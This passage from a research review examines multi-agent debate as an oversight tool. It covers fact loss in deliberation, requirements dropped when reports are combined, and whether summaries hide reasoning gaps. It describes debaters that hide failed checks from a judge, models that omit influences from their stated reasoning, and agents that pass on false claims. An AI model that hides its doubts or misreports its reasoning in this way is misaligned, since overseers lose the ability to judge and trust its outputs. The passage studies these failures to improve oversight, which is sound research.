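The public argument should report the checks and their results, acknowledge the opponent's best point, and name one possible weakness. A debater that follows these instructions shows the judge its most important doubts. But if it privately finds that its side fails a check and omits that check, the judge sees a stronger case than the debater does.

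Software checks only that quotations match the source exactly. This prevents a debater from inventing a quotation, but it can't show whether the quoted words support the claim or whether the next sentence in the source contradicts it.

The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how candid the arguments are. Removing the quotation check, the confidence rating and the requirement to name a weakness lowered F2, a score that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms, only from 86.2 to 85.6. On questions about whether a query was answerable, the score rose by 3 points. The judge could apparently do nearly as well without these disclosures, at least on this task.

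An evaluator who can read a model's private reasoning could count how many of the failed checks recorded there also appear in its public argument. This would measure candour directly, but only about doubts that the model wrote down. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that models sometimes omit an influence from both their thinking and their answer.

The choice of judge also matters more when debaters compete than when they cooperate. Swapping the judge changed the average F2 by 22.9 points when each side tried to win, but by only 0.03 when the debaters were told to seek the truth together. The researchers attribute the smaller change to more balanced transcripts, which any competent judge can evaluate. If so, a low score in competitive debate may reflect the judge's weaknesses as much as the debaters'.

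### Following facts through a deliberation

Later messages can also omit evidence that debaters posted earlier. *The Deliberative Illusion* introduces a method called DelibTrace for tracking these losses:

1. GPT-5 breaks a background text into short factual statements and merges duplicates.
2. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the issue.
3. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no.
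4. The agents discuss the issue for three rounds.
5. After each round, a model lists the facts that appear in each agent's latest message.

The researchers used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human annotators disagreed, and 1,044 issues from news articles. Three people checked a sample of the labels. They agreed less about which facts were critical (an agreement score of 0.54) than about the other labels.

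The survival rate for a group is the share of its starting facts that appear in at least one agent's latest message. If the agents start with ten critical facts and their messages in round two mention six, the rate is 60%. Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained virtually all the critical facts. The rates then fell as follows when every agent read all the others:

| Model | Dilemmas: round 1 / 2 / 3 | News: round 1 / 2 / 3 |
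|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% / 60% / 47% | 66% / 44% / 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% / 85% / 77% | 85% / 73% / 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% / 85% / 78% | 92% / 80% / 72% |

In the worst case, GPT-4.1 agents passing messages along a chain, only 27% of the critical facts from the news articles survived three rounds.

The researchers also report much lower rates for individual agents, but these are misleading as a measure of loss. Each rate is the number of facts an agent kept divided by the number of facts in either its original set or its message. An agent that starts with four facts, repeats them all and adds four it learned from others would score 4/8, or 50%, despite having lost nothing. The group rates avoid this problem because every fact an agent could learn from another is already in the group's starting set.

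GPT-4.1 agents that wrote for three rounds without seeing one another's messages lost 19% of the critical facts from the news articles, compared with 68% for agents in discussion. Interaction therefore accounts for most of the loss, but an agent replying to others has a good reason not to repeat a fact that nobody disputes.

To test whether the losses mattered, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the issue. The share judged misleading rose from 31% after one round to 65% after three for the dilemmas, and from 34% to 58% for the news. The agents also tended to keep general statements and drop specific details, which often qualify them.

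In another test, the researchers chose moral questions with a clear answer that one model had got right when it had the full text. Groups got 19% of these questions wrong. The researchers attribute this to missing facts, but the errors could have other causes. The groups started with divided evidence and assigned positions, and a model that answers correctly once may not do so again.

A group mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 60% of the critical facts in the news, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT models. Most of this advantage comes from including models that repeat more facts, rather than from diversity itself. Groups made up entirely of Gemini or Qwen preserved even more, and the three models averaged 53% to 56% when grouped separately, depending on which agents read each other's output.

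DelibTrace counts only the facts in the latest messages. A fact that drops out in round two still appears in the part of the transcript written before the discussion, so a reader of the full transcript could find it. Someone who read only the last round of GPT-4.1's news discussions would find about a third of the critical facts. The survival rates are therefore most relevant to judges, scorers and summarizers that work from the end of a debate.

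The last round can also hide where a claim came from. In one experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent in each group received false information about a news story, and 59% of the groups' final outputs repeated it, although GPT-4.1 recognized every falsehood when it had the full article. Someone who read only the final output would see a claim the group seemed to accept and wouldn't know that a single agent had introduced it.

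### Requirements lost when an agent combines several reports

A summarizer can also lose information when it combines messages from several debaters. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, using teams that divide up technical work instead of debating. They gave the first agent a requirement with a unique label and checked whether the label reached the final agent.

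In one task, an agent relayed a "Critical Security Constraint" that all software had to come from an approved private registry. Another agent combined this report with a second one and wrote a deployment configuration file. The file covered the number of copies, the update procedure and the resource limits, but left out the registry requirement. Someone who saw only the finished file would have no sign that anything was missing.

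Agents that combined reports dropped the label more often than agents in a chain, where each reads only one predecessor:

| Model | Labels dropped per step in a chain | Labels dropped per step when combining reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% |

The label did not reach the end in 90 of the 180 runs in which an agent combined reports. In 47 of these, the combining agent received the label but left it out. In 22, the label never reached that agent, and in the other 21, a later agent dropped it.

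Mazumder and colleagues searched for exact matches to the labels, so an agent could have kept a requirement but dropped its label. They checked the 47 cases and found none of the label's words in the combined output. This rules out a reworded label, but an agent might still have preserved the rule in other words, such as "use only approved images". In the two cases they describe in detail, the rule itself is missing.

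The lost requirements came from a minority of the reports, often only one. By analogy, a debate summary would be most likely to lose a point that only one debater raised. But these agents had to produce a plan or a file, not report what others had written, so a summarizer told to record every objection might lose less.

### Summaries compared with full histories

Losing text does not always make debaters less accurate. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, compared three ways for debaters to read the earlier rounds: as full text, as a summary written after each round, and as an image of the text that the model converts into a small number of tokens. Three debaters took part in each debate, which lasted five rounds. The table averages the accuracy of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters:

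| Benchmark | Full text | Summary | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.7% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 45.4% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.0% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

Summaries beat full text in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and used less than a third of the tokens. They took slightly longer because a model had to write them. Wu, Sun and colleagues suggest that summaries help by removing the repetition and abandoned lines of reasoning found in a long history.

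In at least one of these settings, the "full" text was incomplete by round five because the history was longer than the model could read, so the researchers had to cut it. That setting therefore compared a summary designed to keep the key arguments with a transcript missing an arbitrary part. A fairer test would use debates short enough for the model to read in full. The science results are also weak evidence, since one model scored only 22% to 23% on questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

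Wu, Sun and colleagues also argue that a group can make up for what each debater's compressed history loses, because different debaters keep different information. For example, if each of three debaters independently has an 80% chance of keeping a fact, there is about a 90% chance that at least two will keep it. If all three read the same summary, they keep or lose the fact together, so that chance is only 80%.

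These results concern how well debaters answer after reading a summary. Evaluating their reasoning requires different information. A debater in round five may not need to see an abandoned argument, but an evaluator needs it to judge whether the debater who made it had a good reason to drop it.

### Missing facts, missing dissent and missing gaps

A summary can omit a fact, a disagreement or a weakness in someone's argument. The coat debate's summary, "All three agreed on $66, since tax applies to the reduced price", does all three:

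| What the summary omits | In the coat debate | How an evaluator could detect the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The discount was 25% and the tax 10% | Compare the summary with a list of the facts in the transcript |
| Dissent | Two of the three debaters first answered $68 | Compare it with each debater's answers from every round |
| A gap in an argument | B switched to $66 without giving a calculation | Work out what B's argument needed, then look for it in B's messages |

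Facts and dissent can disappear separately. When agents in DelibTrace were told to be stubborn, they kept much more varied positions, but the number of facts they preserved changed only slightly. A summary could therefore report both sides of a dispute fairly while leaving out the evidence that would help a reader decide between them.

Dissent sometimes disappears during the debate itself, before the summary is written, as in Shu's program-checking debates. An accurate summary of the last round would then show unanimity, and only the earlier answers would show that the group had been divided.

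Keeping disagreements visible seems to help judges a little. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, debaters that shared their objections with a judge scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher in average F2 than debaters that sought consensus, over ten runs with each of four pairings. The two procedures also had different instructions, so the visible disagreements may account for only part of the difference.

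A gap is harder to detect because it is something the debater left out, and a summarizer may even fill it in. The coat summary appears to credit all three debaters with the point about the reduced price, but B never made it. A rubric scorer that read the summary would probably score B's reasoning too high.

The evidence that summaries conceal weak reasoning is indirect. DelibTrace measures missing facts and the loss of differing positions, Mazumder and colleagues measure missing requirements, and Wu, Sun and colleagues measure the accuracy of final answers. None of these experiments compares reasoning-quality scores based on a transcript with scores based on a summary of the same debate. The claim rests on the inference that a text that drops details and objections probably also drops the signs that an argument was incomplete.

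A short summary could also expose a missing step that a reader would overlook in a long transcript. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments show how well length can hide a flaw. In *MADRAG*, the second round gave the judge more to read but made the judge's marks worse.

### Scoring the same debates from transcripts and summaries

An experiment could test the inference directly:

1. Collect debates in which experts agree that every debater's argument is complete.
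2. Make a flawed copy of each debate by deleting one necessary step from a debater's argument, without changing its answer. Also remove any place where another debater supplies the missing step.
3. Have a model summarize the sound and flawed versions without knowing which is which.
4. Make an extract of the same length as each summary, using sentences copied from the transcript.
5. Give each scorer only one version of a debate, and have it grade the debater's reasoning and name any missing step.

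Comparing the summaries with the extracts would separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. If scorers missed the gap in both, shortening the text would be enough to explain why. If they missed it mainly in the summaries, the rewriting probably hid it.

Comparing average scores for transcripts and summaries would not be enough, because a scorer may simply prefer the summary's tidier style. The useful quantity is how much less a gap costs a debater in the summary. If $T$ is the average score from transcripts and $S$ the average score from summaries,

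$$\text{concealment}=(T_{\text{sound}}-T_{\text{flawed}})-(S_{\text{sound}}-S_{\text{flawed}}).$$

Suppose sound arguments score 8 out of 10 and flawed ones score 5 in transcripts, while in summaries they score 9 and 8. The difference falls from 3 points to 1, so concealment is 2 points. If summaries only added a point for style to every argument, concealment would be zero. A negative value would mean that summaries made gaps in reasoning easier to see.

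The researchers should also count how many missing steps the scorers find, since rubric scorers often give nearly everything top marks. If scorers found 60% of the gaps in transcripts and 40% in summaries, about 100 flawed debates in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human scorers should read at least some of the debates, because a model scorer may miss the same gaps as the model that wrote the summary.
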